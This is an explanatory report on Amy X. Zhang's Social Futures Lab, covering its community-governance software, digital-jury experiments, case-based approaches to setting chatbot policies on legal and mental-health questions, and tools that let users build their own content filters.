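# Amy X. Zhang's Social Futures Lab: agenda, students and influence

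## What is the Social Futures Lab, and how did it try to share power over online platforms?

The Social Futures Lab is a research group led by computer scientist Amy X. Zhang at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in Seattle. It works in social computing, the study and design of software through which people interact, such as forums, chat groups and social media. Its stated aim is to reimagine such systems "to empower people and improve society". Much of its work concerns content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes, hides, labels or shows less) and community governance (members of an online group making and enforcing its rules). Since 2023 the lab has also worked on AI systems, at first with a grant from OpenAI.

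Zhang came to these subjects through research on online discussion. Her curriculum vitae lists a 2019 doctorate from MIT, with a thesis on systems that let groups sort and summarise their own conversations, and then a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. She started as a professor at Washington in September 2020 and received tenure in August 2025, according to her home page.

When UW News (2023) asked four researchers what was wrong with the large social platforms, Zhang named the "centralization of power". A company decides what may appear, and what goes to the top of the feed, for millions of people. Outsiders have little way to hold it accountable, and a single outlook, often that of staff in Silicon Valley, fits badly with many communities and cultures. Two years later, on receiving a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists, Zhang told the Allen School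 that she wanted to redesign social systems "to give greater agency to users". Users can gain agency collectively, when a community decides its rules together, or individually, when each person gets controls over what they see. Collective decisions still bind the members who are outvoted. The lab has pursued both kinds of agency, and its work on platforms began with the collective kind.

The people who did most of the work come from several disciplines. Inyoung Cheong, for example, is a legal scholar and former media regulator in South Korea. The roles and advisers in the table come from Zhang's 2024 curriculum vitae. Later positions come from Wang's and Cheong's home pages and, for Kevin Feng, from DUB (2026), the university's network of human-computer interaction researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's undated biography, *Kevin Feng*, lists the same department for him.

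| Member | Field and role | Co-adviser | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| K. J. Kevin Feng | Human-centred design; PhD student from 2021 | David McDonald | University of Washington, 2026 |
| Quan Ze (Jim) Chen | Computer science; PhD student, then postdoc 2023–24 | Franziska Roesner (as postdoc) | Postdoc at Washington, 2024 |
| Leijie Wang | Computer science; PhD student from 2022 | None | Fifth-year PhD student, seeking jobs for 2026–27 |
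| Inyoung Cheong | Law; visiting researcher 2023–24 | Tadayoshi Kohno (PhD adviser) | Postdoc at Princeton from October 2024 |
| Ruotong Wang | Computer science; PhD student from 2020 | None | PhD student, 2024 |
| Alicia Guo | Computer science; PhD student from 2023 | Jeffrey Heer | PhD student, 2024 |
| Shagun Jhaver | Social computing; postdoc 2020–21 | None | Professor at Rutgers, 2024 |
| Nicholas Vincent | Social computing; postdoc 2023 | Seth Frey | Professor at Simon Fraser, 2024 |

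### PolicyKit and Pika

Most platforms give online groups one form of government, in which administrators and moderators hold broad powers and ordinary members hold almost none. The arrangement goes back to bulletin boards and mailing lists, where one technical person had to run the server, and it continued after that was no longer necessary. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021), which Zhang co-wrote, points out that most community software lacks juries, term limits, political parties and formal debates. Groups that want them must build them outside the platform or run them by hand, which takes extra work, so rule by one person or a few emerges more easily than democracy.

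Zhang published PolicyKit in 2020 with Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein of Stanford to try to remove that burden. The open-source software connects to a platform such as Slack or Reddit and carries out executable policies, which are community rules written as code. Its design separates an action, which is anything a member tries to do, from a procedure, which is how the group decides whether to allow the action.

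*Pika*, a later paper from the lab (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of Bob, who tries to rename the channel #general in a Slack group where a random jury of members must approve any change to a channel's name.

1. Slack notifies PolicyKit of the event through a webhook, an automatic message from one web service to another.
2. PolicyKit treats the renaming as a proposal and checks it against the group's written policies. The jury rule covers channel names, so it applies.
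3. The software draws the jurors (a small group might set the number at three) and collects their votes. They need not be online together, because PolicyKit keeps the proposal open and goes on checking the count.
4. If enough jurors vote yes, PolicyKit carries out the renaming on Slack. Otherwise it blocks the change.

A group could use the same jury procedure to decide on new members or deleted messages, because it isn't specific to channel names. A change to the policies can also count as an action, so a group can require a vote before anyone changes the voting rule. This feature affects power the most, because an administrator who promises elections can normally cancel them too.

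A group can use PolicyKit without becoming democratic, since "benevolent dictator" is one of the procedures it can run. Schneider and colleagues concede that such flexible tools could serve oppressive regimes as well as free ones. They suspect the result would still be more accountable than what platforms offer now, but they present this as a claim to test. Whoever already controls a group also has to agree to install the software.

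PolicyKit also required its users to know the programming language Python. Power may therefore pass from a group's administrators to its programmers, and members who cannot read the code cannot check what it does. Pika, which Leijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces the code with a web form. In Bob's case, the person writing the rule picks the event "rename a channel", then adds filters so that the rule covers only ordinary members and only #general. Next, they choose a procedure, here a jury, and set the number of jurors and the votes needed. After that come optional extras, such as a reminder to people who have not voted, and the messages to send when the vote ends. Pika translates the completed form into Python, and PolicyKit runs it.

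Ten non-programmers with experience governing online communities tried Pika on two tasks. The first was to create a policy requiring a consensus vote on every invitation to a private channel. The second was to create a policy that started a ranked vote for administrators when someone typed a command listing the candidates. Nine of the ten completed the first task, and seven of the nine who attempted the second completed it. The researchers also recruited seven programmers, who used Pika for both tasks and then wrote one of the two policies in Python.

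| Author and tool | Vote on invitations | Election of administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-programmers with Pika | 7.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Programmers with Pika | 3.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Programmers writing Python for PolicyKit | 19.9 minutes | 21.6 minutes |

The paper's headline result is therefore that non-programmers using the form were about 2.5 times faster than programmers writing code. The averages leave out people who failed a task, which makes the non-programmers look slightly faster than they were. But the programmers could copy from a worked example and did not have to debug, so real coding would have taken longer. Programmers rated Pika 75.85 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and PolicyKit 35.45, a large gap, though the samples were small.

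The participants also proposed more than 25 policies. Pika could express most of them once any missing components had been programmed. It could not handle rules that depend on a lasting condition, such as holding an election when an administrator has been inactive for a month, because it responds only to events. Four of the ten non-programmers spent half their time wording the messages that members would receive, such as a welcome to a newcomer or an explanation of a result. *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024), by Namavari, Wang and colleagues, describes MlsGov, a prototype they built for end-to-end encrypted groups, whose messages the platform cannot read. MlsGov supports group votes and lets members report abuse to the platform while unreported messages stay private.

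### Digital juries

A vote of all members may suit a Slack group, but it is hard to imagine for every disputed post on Facebook. In a 2020 paper, Zhang and Jenny Fan, then a master's student in design engineering at Harvard, proposed digital juries for large platforms. A small panel of randomly chosen users would deliberate on a post and decide whether it stays up. The reasoning comes from the courts. Jurors do not work for the company, and they bring the norms of the people who live under its rules.

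If this reasoning is right, users should accept a jury's decisions more readily than those of the company's own staff or software. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), a mostly Stanford-based team that included Zhang, tested this in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They measured perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept an authority, not whether it deserves acceptance.

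The researchers began with 58 real Facebook posts that might break the rules on hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, and selected nine on which opinion was widely split. One was included by mistake, but leaving it out did not change the size or direction of the effects. They then recruited US Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 93 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw four decisions, one from each of four sources: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a digital jury. The researchers randomly chose which post to pair with each source and whether the decision was to remove the post or leave it up. The descriptions of the jury and the expert panel were almost identical. Each had six members who deliberated by video and reached a unanimous verdict. The two groups differed only in who their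 members were and in the training jurors received in Facebook's rules.

Participants rated each decision on five questions, covering satisfaction, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using the process and whether the process should have the authority to decide. The total score had a possible range of 20 points.

The team had predicted that juries would come first, but expert panels did, scoring 1.68 points above juries and 1.81 above algorithms. Both differences were statistically significant, but the panels' 1.02-point lead over contractors was not. Juries did not differ significantly from algorithms (0.13 points higher) or from contractors (0.66 lower). With standard errors of about 0.6, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but its results don't support the idea that juries beat the methods platforms already use. The Allen School's 2025 profile of Zhang states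 that people saw juries as more procedurally just than algorithms and contractors. That ranking does not come from the 2022 experiment and may come from the earlier jury paper.

Participants' comments help to explain the result. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent that nobody would vet them properly. Few mentioned independence from Facebook, the main theoretical argument for juries, as a reason for trusting anyone. Participants seem to have wanted a panel, but not one made up of people like themselves. Forty-two per cent said in some form that several moderators were more trustworthy or impartial than one.

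People judged the process largely by whether they agreed with its decision. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised a decision's legitimacy score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and juries.

The claim that users will find juries more legitimate looks weak, at least for contested posts on a platform of strangers. Juries can still be defended on the principle that people who live under rules should help apply them, which does not depend on a survey. Pan and colleagues propose combining juries with expertise. An expert might sit with a jury and guide its deliberation, jurors might need some credential, and an independent expert panel might draft the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. They also suggest publishing jurors' reasons, to address the fear that peers would be unaccountable. The experiment did not test any of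 these hybrids, so how they would appeal to users is not known.

The study's limits matter for the rest of the lab's work. Participants read a few sentences about each process but never sat on a jury or faced one. The questions covered enforcing rules but not making them. The researchers also deliberately left out moderation by communities, so a jury of acquaintances in Bob's Slack group might fare better or worse.

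### The cost in time

Elections and juries take time, and most people don't join an online group to run it. When a few moderators do all the work, they complain about the hours spent filtering posts and burn out from constant exposure to abuse, as Schneider and colleagues note. Sharing the work would relieve these moderators, provided that other members do their share.

Zhang's answer in the UW News interview was to build tools for "users or communities who don't have lots of time and resources". Her example was a way for people facing harassment to share word lists and blocks with others in the same position. With PolicyKit and Pika, nobody has to count votes, chase absentees or carry out the result by hand. Communities can also choose procedures that take up less of their members' time. If a jury of three decides, the other members don't have to take part, and under "liquid democracy",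 which Pika also offers, people can hand their vote to someone they trust.

However, no software shortens the time it takes to read a dispute and think about it. The Pika study does not establish how serious this problem is, because its participants wrote rules for imaginary communities. Turnout in a real community after some months, when the novelty has worn off, would be better evidence.

A community could instead save the most time by having a language model, an AI system that answers requests in ordinary language, enforce its rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes what the community might lose. Volunteers learn how their rules work by applying them to particular cases, and they revise the rules accordingly. If a model decides the cases, that knowledge fades, and members may start to reword their rules to suit what the model can interpret. The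 paper predicts these effects but does not measure them. Its argument suggests that a group learns to govern itself partly through the time-consuming work of doing so, which makes it harder for automation alone to answer the objection that self-government takes too much time.

### Advice and adoption

The large companies sought Zhang's views. She sat on the academic advisory board of Birdwatch in 2021 and 2022, when Twitter was developing it. Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, invites ordinary users to add context to misleading posts. Facebook asked for her input on Community Review, another programme that involved ordinary users in judging content, and in 2022 she spoke about digital juries at a governance workshop at Meta, Facebook's parent company. None of this is evidence that the companies adopted a design of hers, and neither her curriculum vitae nor the Allen School credits her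 or the lab with any feature of Birdwatch or Community Review.

Zhang has closer ties to the Metagovernance Project, a community of researchers and practitioners who experiment with ways of governing online groups. She has been its research director since 2020, and in April of that year she presented PolicyKit at its seminar (Zhang 2020, *PolicyKit*). PolicyKit also uses the project's Gateway library to work with different platforms through one set of commands.

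Few ordinary communities have used PolicyKit. When Wang and colleagues recruited programmers for the Pika study, they did not ask for experience with it, because only a few communities were actively using it. PolicyKit has drawn more attention from researchers. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) names both PolicyKit and digital juries among a new generation of tools for self-government, but adds that online communities still lack widely available, production-scale software for moving to democratic rule.

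## How did case law become a proposal for governing language models?

Two people can apply the same written rule to the same post and reach opposite decisions. Quan Ze (Jim) Chen was studying this problem in groups of human raters shortly before the lab turned to language models. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) trace it to two causes. The item may be ambiguous, for example because a rater sees an angry comment without the post it answered, or raters may each be sure of different answers. Extra context helps with ambiguity and discussion helps with disagreement, so a group that picks the wrong remedy wastes its effort.

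The two researchers had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, added context cut ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines produced through deliberation cut disagreement by 22.2 per cent for word pairs and 11.2 per cent for comments. But when every item received added context, disagreement rose by about 2 per cent for word pairs and 3.5 per cent for comments.

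### A grant from OpenAI

The lab's first AI project applied this interest in hard judgments to chatbots. "Democratic Inputs to AI", a 2023 programme to test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems, funded the work. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The lab's team was Kevin Feng, Chen, Inyoung Cheong, Zhang and King Xia, a practising attorney. Zhang had already drawn on courts for the idea of digital juries, and the team now borrowed precedent, the practice of deciding a new case by looking at how similar ones were decided. In 2025 Zhang described a broader plan to apply offline institutions to the governance of AI.

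AI companies were then relying on general principles. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models partly on AI-generated feedback based on a written list of principles called a constitution. The team argues on its University of Washington project page that such principles are hard to apply in everyday situations. "Be as harmless as possible" gives little guidance to a chatbot that someone is using for therapy, and the same answer might be legal for one user and illegal for another.

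Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, therefore proposed collecting detailed scenarios and people's judgments on how an AI system should respond to each. The collection would supplement a constitution, not replace it. People can use a principle to think of cases to collect, and the judged cases can lead them to rewrite the principle. Feng and colleagues liken this to "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. They also point out that a repository isn't trained into any one model, so a community could move it to another.

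### The guest who won't leave

The team began with 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, which it called seed cases. They came from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from legal cases that Xia knew. One is from a person who let a man stay in their apartment as a favour. The man has no job, his daughter is there too, and he won't leave. He hit the writer when they asked for money he owed them. The lease lets guests stay for 72 hours, and he has been there far longer. The writer is considering a lawyer and cheaper options, and asks what would be best to do.

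A principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't determine how the chatbot should respond. If the chatbot refuses to help, the user is still living with a violent man. If it gives confident advice, the user may follow it and provoke him or break local law.

The second step was to ask experts what the answer depends on. In August 2023, twenty experts discussed seed cases in small online workshops (six according to the lab's early accounts, seven according to its 2024 paper). They looked at several types of response, including a refusal, a follow-up question and a specific answer that cites laws, and said which they would be content for a member of the public to receive. They also named the circumstances that influenced their choices, which the team calls dimensions. The team counted 28 dimensions at first and 25 in its final analysis.

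Several of these dimensions apply to the case of the guest. Location matters because lease law varies from place to place. A good answer also depends on what the lease says and whether the writer can afford a lawyer. The chatbot has only one side of the story, and its advice could affect the daughter.

The third step turns each case into many. The team gave GPT-4 a seed case, a dimension and the number of versions to write, *n*. A larger *n* also makes the differences between versions finer. In the published example, a mobile-game company asks about its legal strategy, and the dimension is whether its advertisers collect data. With *n* = 3, GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers take no part in collecting data, one in which they collect it but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. For the guest, the dimension might be how long he stays: one week,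 two months or a year. The best response could differ between versions, because in some places a guest who stays long enough gains a tenant's rights.

Members of the public then judge the responses as crowd workers. Each worker sees a case with five possible responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. A worker might rate advice to confront the guest as harmful because the guest has already hit someone. Workers can also correct versions that make no sense. When a new question arrives, a chatbot could look up the most similar cases and respond in the way people approved.

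The lab had begun to collect public judgments when it wrote its project page, but the page gives no results. The step that would make the process democratic therefore has the least evidence behind it. The team justifies this step by arguing that people accept decisions they dislike if they consider the process legitimate. The 2022 experiment on digital juries gives some reason to doubt this, because participants judged each process largely by whether they agreed with its decision.

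### What the lawyers wanted

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) analysed the workshops in detail in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*. The participants were twelve attorneys, four law teachers, three students and a researcher, and nearly all worked in the United States. They considered seven types of response and mostly preferred those in the middle of the range, such as listing relevant laws or helping the user to work through the question. Nobody chose a content warning alone, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend an action.

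Most of the experts accepted a chatbot giving legal information but had reservations about it giving legal opinions. Cheong and colleagues explain the difference with a method that law students learn: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. The first two steps count as information and the last two as opinion. A chatbot could tell the writer that the problem involves eviction and assault, and explain how eviction works in their state. It should not predict whether they would win in court, weigh the cost of a lawyer against the alternatives or tell them what to do. The writer asked for the best thing to do, so on this view they would not get a direct answer.

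The experts gave several reasons for caution:

- Lawyers are liable for negligent advice, while AI companies use disclaimers to leave the risk with users.
- Conversations with a lawyer are privileged, but a court can order a company to hand over chats.
- US states prohibit unlicensed people from giving legal advice.
- Users often don't know which facts matter.

The University of Washington paper *To Advise or Not to Advise?* gives the example of a DACA recipient (an immigrant with temporary protection from deportation) charged with drink-driving. A conviction could lead to deportation, which might change the whole plea-bargaining strategy, but a chatbot can't realistically ask about DACA whenever someone mentions drink-driving.

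Many participants therefore wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does on a first call. Even this was controversial, and one participant objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them was beginning "to make the AI become your lawyer". Participants who used AI more in their daily lives were more open to tailored answers, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only 20 participants and the regression as a whole was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

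Chatbots have since moved away from the experts' advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) covers 23 models released since 2023 and attributes a decline in refusals to AI companies' decisions. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found some of the advice poor and at times dangerous, partly because the chatbots did not ask for relevant facts. The attorneys' findings confirm what the experts feared in 2023. They support the experts' wish for follow-up questions more than their objection to chatbots giving opinions, because a chatbot that asked the right questions might give sound advice.

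The public may not want the caution that lawyers recommend. *Objection Overruled!* (2024), which discusses the principles from Cheong's study, found that lay people could tell a language model's advice from a lawyer's and still preferred the model's. Lawyers also have a professional interest in who may give legal advice. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consult clients, and that critics blame the rules against unlicensed practice for making legal help less affordable.

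### Deciding by precedent

A repository of past cases is worth building only if it leads to better decisions than written rules do. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this on content moderation and toxicity ratings, using a three-step method.

1. Software converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
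2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the new decision. If six of nine precedents ended in removal, the comment comes down. The closest precedent settles a tie, and if there are no precedents at all, the closest retrieved case decides.

The researchers compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on rules, which were either a Reddit community's published guidelines or a set of instructions for rating toxicity. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, or the average rating from people with similar experience of toxic posts. Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 crowd workers took part, and the researchers ran the same comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with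 rules, in percentage points.

| Task and group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had also been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderation, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation, r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation, r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Precedents clearly did better in four of the five groups. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole, a forum for judging personal conflicts, differed because its moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases. The gains for people on Reddit are based on only ten comments for r/Coronavirus and 20 for r/Games. The GPT-4 Turbo results come from a model that is now several generations old. A current model might apply the written rules much better, which would leave less for precedents to improve.

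Participants also gave their own decisions after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, though in r/AmItheAsshole they were, by 20 points. The method worked mostly by restricting people's discretion rather than by showing them relevant examples.

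This makes decisions more consistent, but success is measured by agreement with past decisions. If a community's moderators had treated some members unfairly, the method would repeat that unfairness and score well for doing so. A written principle could at least forbid such treatment, which is one reason to keep a constitution alongside the cases.

Retrieval is harder when a chatbot serves groups with different values, because two questions with similar wording may divide people in different ways. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of pluralistic alignment, which means making AI behaviour reflect the values of several groups instead of one average preference. SPICA keeps a bank of scenarios and puts some of them into the model's prompt as examples. Examples are usually chosen only for their similarity to the new question, but SPICA also considers how the groups'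 values differ. In an evaluation with input from 544 people in four demographic groups, its measures retrieved examples that fitted people's preferences more closely.

SPICA adapts a model to each group, which leaves open what a chatbot should do when one answer has to serve every group. *PICACO*, a later paper on steering models through their prompts, reports that models struggle to reconcile several values in a single prompt.

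### Writing policies from cases

Chen and Zhang also worked with a team at Carnegie Mellon University on using cases to write rules. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which community members vote on whether to allow a concrete case, whatever the current policy says, and then propose or revise policies to match the votes. If members agree about the case but not about the policy, they need better wording, but if they disagree about the case itself, new wording won't help and they have to discuss what they want.

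Students in two university courses used PolicyCraft to decide how they could use generative AI in their coursework. Their policies had stronger support and more consensus than those of students whose software did not guide them to draw on cases. Instructors and students then refined the policies, and the courses adopted them. This is the clearest example of the lab's case-based work producing rules that people had to follow, although the rules were for students and not for an AI model. A class is also an easy setting for making rules, since its members meet regularly and an instructor can settle any remaining disagreements.

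The lab's work on policies for models continued with OpenAI. From January to April 2024, nine mental-health experts helped design policies for OpenAI's models in 19 workshops, each attended by at least one member of the research team. The experts sorted example questions into categories, then drafted rules and voted on them. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts also wanted to see quickly how a rule would change a model's answers. The researchers built a tool for this purpose, also called PolicyPad, in which a group writes a policy in a shared document while each member tests it on a model in a private sidebar. The researchers call this practice policy prototyping, after the way designers test rough versions of a product.

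Twenty-two experts, 10 from mental health and 12 from law, then tried PolicyPad in eight groups. They wrote more novel policies with it than with a baseline system. Novelty was judged against OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The new policies included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert and on getting key information early in a conversation. The latter would help with the guest, because the chatbot would ask where the apartment is, and perhaps whether the writer is safe, before giving advice. But a novel rule isn't necessarily a good one, and a company may have already considered and rejected it.

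### Who chooses the cases and the judges?

The people who assemble a case repository have a lot of influence over what it covers. The lab's seed cases came from one English-language forum and one attorney's experience, and nearly all the experts knew mainly US law. Cheong and colleagues concede that other legal systems might call for different answers. GPT-4 wrote variations on the seed cases, but these can't add a kind of problem that nobody thought to include. Feng and colleagues left for future work any questions that are far from existing cases.

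Conflicting precedents are also a problem, because Case Law Grounding counts them, whereas a court would explain why one fits better than another. If most precedents favoured telling the writer to call the police, and two advised against it because a child was present, the majority would win, even though the child's presence might be the most important fact in the guest's case. Chen and Zhang accept that this is a simplification and suggest adding fuller reasoning by analogy.

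In the original plan, experts named the dimensions and the public judged the responses. In PolicyPad, the experts write the policy themselves. Feng and colleagues classify this as "co-design", which uses participants' expertise to make a product, and distinguish it from participatory design, which is more strongly committed to democratic legitimacy and sharing power. This goal is more modest than the 2023 grant's. It makes sense where the public can't easily spot a mistake, as with eviction law. However, legal expertise isn't enough to decide how much risk someone who can't afford a lawyer should be free to take.

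Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* raises the more basic objection that an approach isn't democratic if OpenAI and its competitors set the agenda and make the important decisions. The mental-health workshops fit this description fairly well. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set the agenda for each session, although the researchers did their own analysis.

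On the question of who should judge, the lab's project page proposes that the people affected by an AI system, whether the general public or a particular community, help decide the precedents. This doesn't oblige a company to follow them. PolicyKit can carry out the result of a vote on Slack, but a case repository can't impose its precedents on a company's model, and there is no public evidence that any deployed model uses the lab's repository.

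The approach has had some influence through people. Chen, who worked on nearly all of these projects, is now at the AI & Democracy Foundation, according to the PolicyPad paper. The foundation maintains the framework in *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), which sets out milestones towards democratic AI and helps organisations make their decisions about AI more legitimate. Chen's move connects the lab to that effort, but it doesn't show that the framework drew on case repositories.

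## How much control can individual users take over what they see?

In the lab's second line of work, people set filters and feeds for themselves, without needing a vote or a jury.

The simplest control is a word filter, a list of phrases that hides any post containing one of them. YouTube creators use word filters on the comments under their videos. The 19 creators interviewed for *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation* (Jhaver, 2022) struggled to write good filters and keep them organized because they couldn't easily tell what the filters caught.

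Shagun Jhaver, a former postdoc at the lab, built FilterBuddy with Chen, Zhang and another colleague to solve this problem. According to Rutgers University, it shows creators what a filter would catch before they switch it on, charts what the filter catches over time and lets creators build on each other's filters. A creator can import a ready-made list of sexist or racist terms and then adjust the setting for each phrase. The anti-hate organisation ADL also reports that creators want filters they can share and adapt.

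### Toggles, sliders and word lists

Ordinary users have different needs from creators. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, asked 24 active social media users to try four controls on a simulated feed of 30 comments, 20 of them toxic to some degree:

- a toggle that hid every toxic comment
- a word filter
- an "intensity" slider that hid the most toxic comments first and then milder ones
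- a "proportion" slider that hid a growing share of the toxic comments, chosen at random.

Many participants did not know what the software meant by "toxic". One could not see why the slider treated one insulting comment as worse than another. Extra levels on a slider did not help people who saw no difference between them. Word filters were easier to understand, but they ignore context. An Australian participant pointed out that a swear word on many block lists is often harmless in Australia, and others worried that word filters would hide posts by minorities who have reclaimed a slur.

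The controls also took effort. One participant, who used social media to unwind at lunch, did not want to spend the break "designing or customizing or engineering" for free. Another said that thinking of every offensive word would be a lot of work. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a separate study of disabled social media users, describes a creator who posted about chronic illness and blocked the word "herbal" to stop people advertising miracle cures. She then worried about losing genuine comments about herbal tea.

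Many participants hesitated to filter strictly because they feared missing something. One worried more about missing important posts than about seeing toxic ones. A woman who had received rape threats wanted threatening posts to stay visible because they might be signs of danger offline. Platforms therefore can't assume that the people who suffer the most abuse want the strictest filter.

Jhaver and colleagues chose participants who seemed familiar with these tools or likely to benefit from them, so other users may be less willing to try them. Participants often used example comments to work out what a setting did, and some wanted to set their filters by pointing to posts they disliked.

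### Three ways to build a classifier

A content classifier is software that sorts posts or images into categories, such as "hide" and "show". Platforms run classifiers for all their users at once. Leijie Wang, who led the work on Pika, has since studied how people who don't program can make their own classifiers.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for non-programmers to make personal moderation filters: labelling example comments, writing rules, and describing what they wanted to a language model in a prompt. The 37 participants had 15 minutes with each system.

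The researchers measured more than accuracy, which can mislead when unwanted comments are rare. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are unwanted. A filter that catches nothing is still 80 per cent accurate. Now suppose that another filter catches 25 comments, of which 15 are unwanted. Its recall, the share of unwanted comments it catches, is 15/20, or 0.75. Its precision, the share of its catches that are unwanted, is 15/25, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

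F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Prompting, labelling and rules did not differ significantly in accuracy. But prompting had higher recall, by 0.205 over labelling and 0.232 over rules, so it would catch about four or five more of every 20 unwanted comments than the other methods. Its F1 score was also higher, by 0.141 over labelling and 0.105 over rules.

People did not always prefer prompting. Labelling suited those who could recognise unwanted comments but not describe the type. Rules worked for preferences tied to specific words, such as a particular topic, while prompts were convenient for anything a person could explain in a sentence or two. All three methods were harder to use for correcting a filter's mistakes than for creating the filter. Some participants added misclassified comments to their prompts as examples or wrote prompts that looked like rules.

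### Correcting a filter's mistakes

Automatic prompt optimisers can make these corrections. They take a set of labelled comments, pick some that the filter got wrong and have a language model rewrite the prompt, usually several times. But the user can guide them only by adding labels, and the final prompt may be long and hard to follow.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a system of the same name that lets the user direct this process. The system divides a prompt into a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone. The paper gives the example of Sarah, a fictional YouTuber who wants to find comments that share knowledge about technology products.

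1. Sarah describes the filter or supplies a comment of the kind she wants.
2. The language model classifies each comment five times, and the majority decides. If the five results differ, the description may be ambiguous, so the system gives priority to such comments when it asks Sarah to label 20. Her labels might show that she counts electric cars as technology products.
3. When she later finds mistakes, Sarah can pick one and explain what went wrong, or review a group of mistakes that seem to have the same cause.
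4. The system suggests edits, each of which adds or changes an item in one of the two lists. It also estimates how many mistakes each edit would fix or introduce, and Sarah chooses between them.

Sixteen social media users compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an automatic optimiser. Each participant labelled 200 comments, and the researchers kept 100 of these for the final test. After three rounds of changes, the average F1 score was 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 with ProTeGi, so involving users in the changes did not make the filters measurably better. All 16 participants still preferred Promptimizer for refining a filter, although they found it mentally demanding.

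They also believed it had improved their filters more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, but can't rule out that the effort itself biased their judgment. An average score counts all errors of the same type equally, but a user may have good reason to care more about some than others. One participant, for example, focused on comments that were xenophobic or racist rather than merely mean.

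The researchers then built Promptimizer into Puffin, a tool for managing YouTube comments, and ten creators used it for three weeks. Their channels ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. The creators made 41 filters, 23 to deal with unwanted comments and 18 to find welcome ones. A creator who covers natural disasters used a filter to catch conspiracy theories, and another filter collected questions about spinal cord injuries and life in a wheelchair. The filters did badly when they needed information from outside the comment. One creator's filter for personal attacks could not distinguish two viewers insulting each other from viewers insulting her.

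Six of the ten creators were interested in using Puffin after the study. Most of the others said they had too few comments to need it. The researchers had paid the creators and asked them to refine their filters at least three times a week, so the study does not show how often creators would refine them unprompted.

Images raise a further difficulty because people may not have decided what they want to filter out. Someone who wants to hide "gory" pictures, for example, might be unsure about surgery or stage make-up. Wang, an intern at Google in 2024 and 2025, worked on this problem with researchers there. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a concept's name and a short description. The user looks at borderline images to decide what the concept covers, and the software uses those decisions to write a better prompt.

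The team evaluated the system in 18 live sessions of 90 minutes each. Each participant used Agile Deliberation in one session and worked through a different concept by hand in another. Agile Deliberation improved F1 by up to 11 per cent over classifiers given only a description. Participants reported less workload and frustration than with the manual method, and all of them preferred the new system. However, 18 sessions at two per person means only nine people took part, and 11 per cent is the best result, not the typical one. Ninety minutes on one concept may be reasonable for a professional moderator but is a lot to ask of someone filtering their own feed.

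### Steering a feed

Filters remove posts, but most of what people see depends on what a platform recommends. Recommendation algorithms learn from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, so a person who can't resist video-game clips will get more of them, even if they would rather watch something else. Kevin Feng, Zhang and others explored "teachable" feeds in a 2024 paper. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite it among proposals to let people express their preferences through examples.

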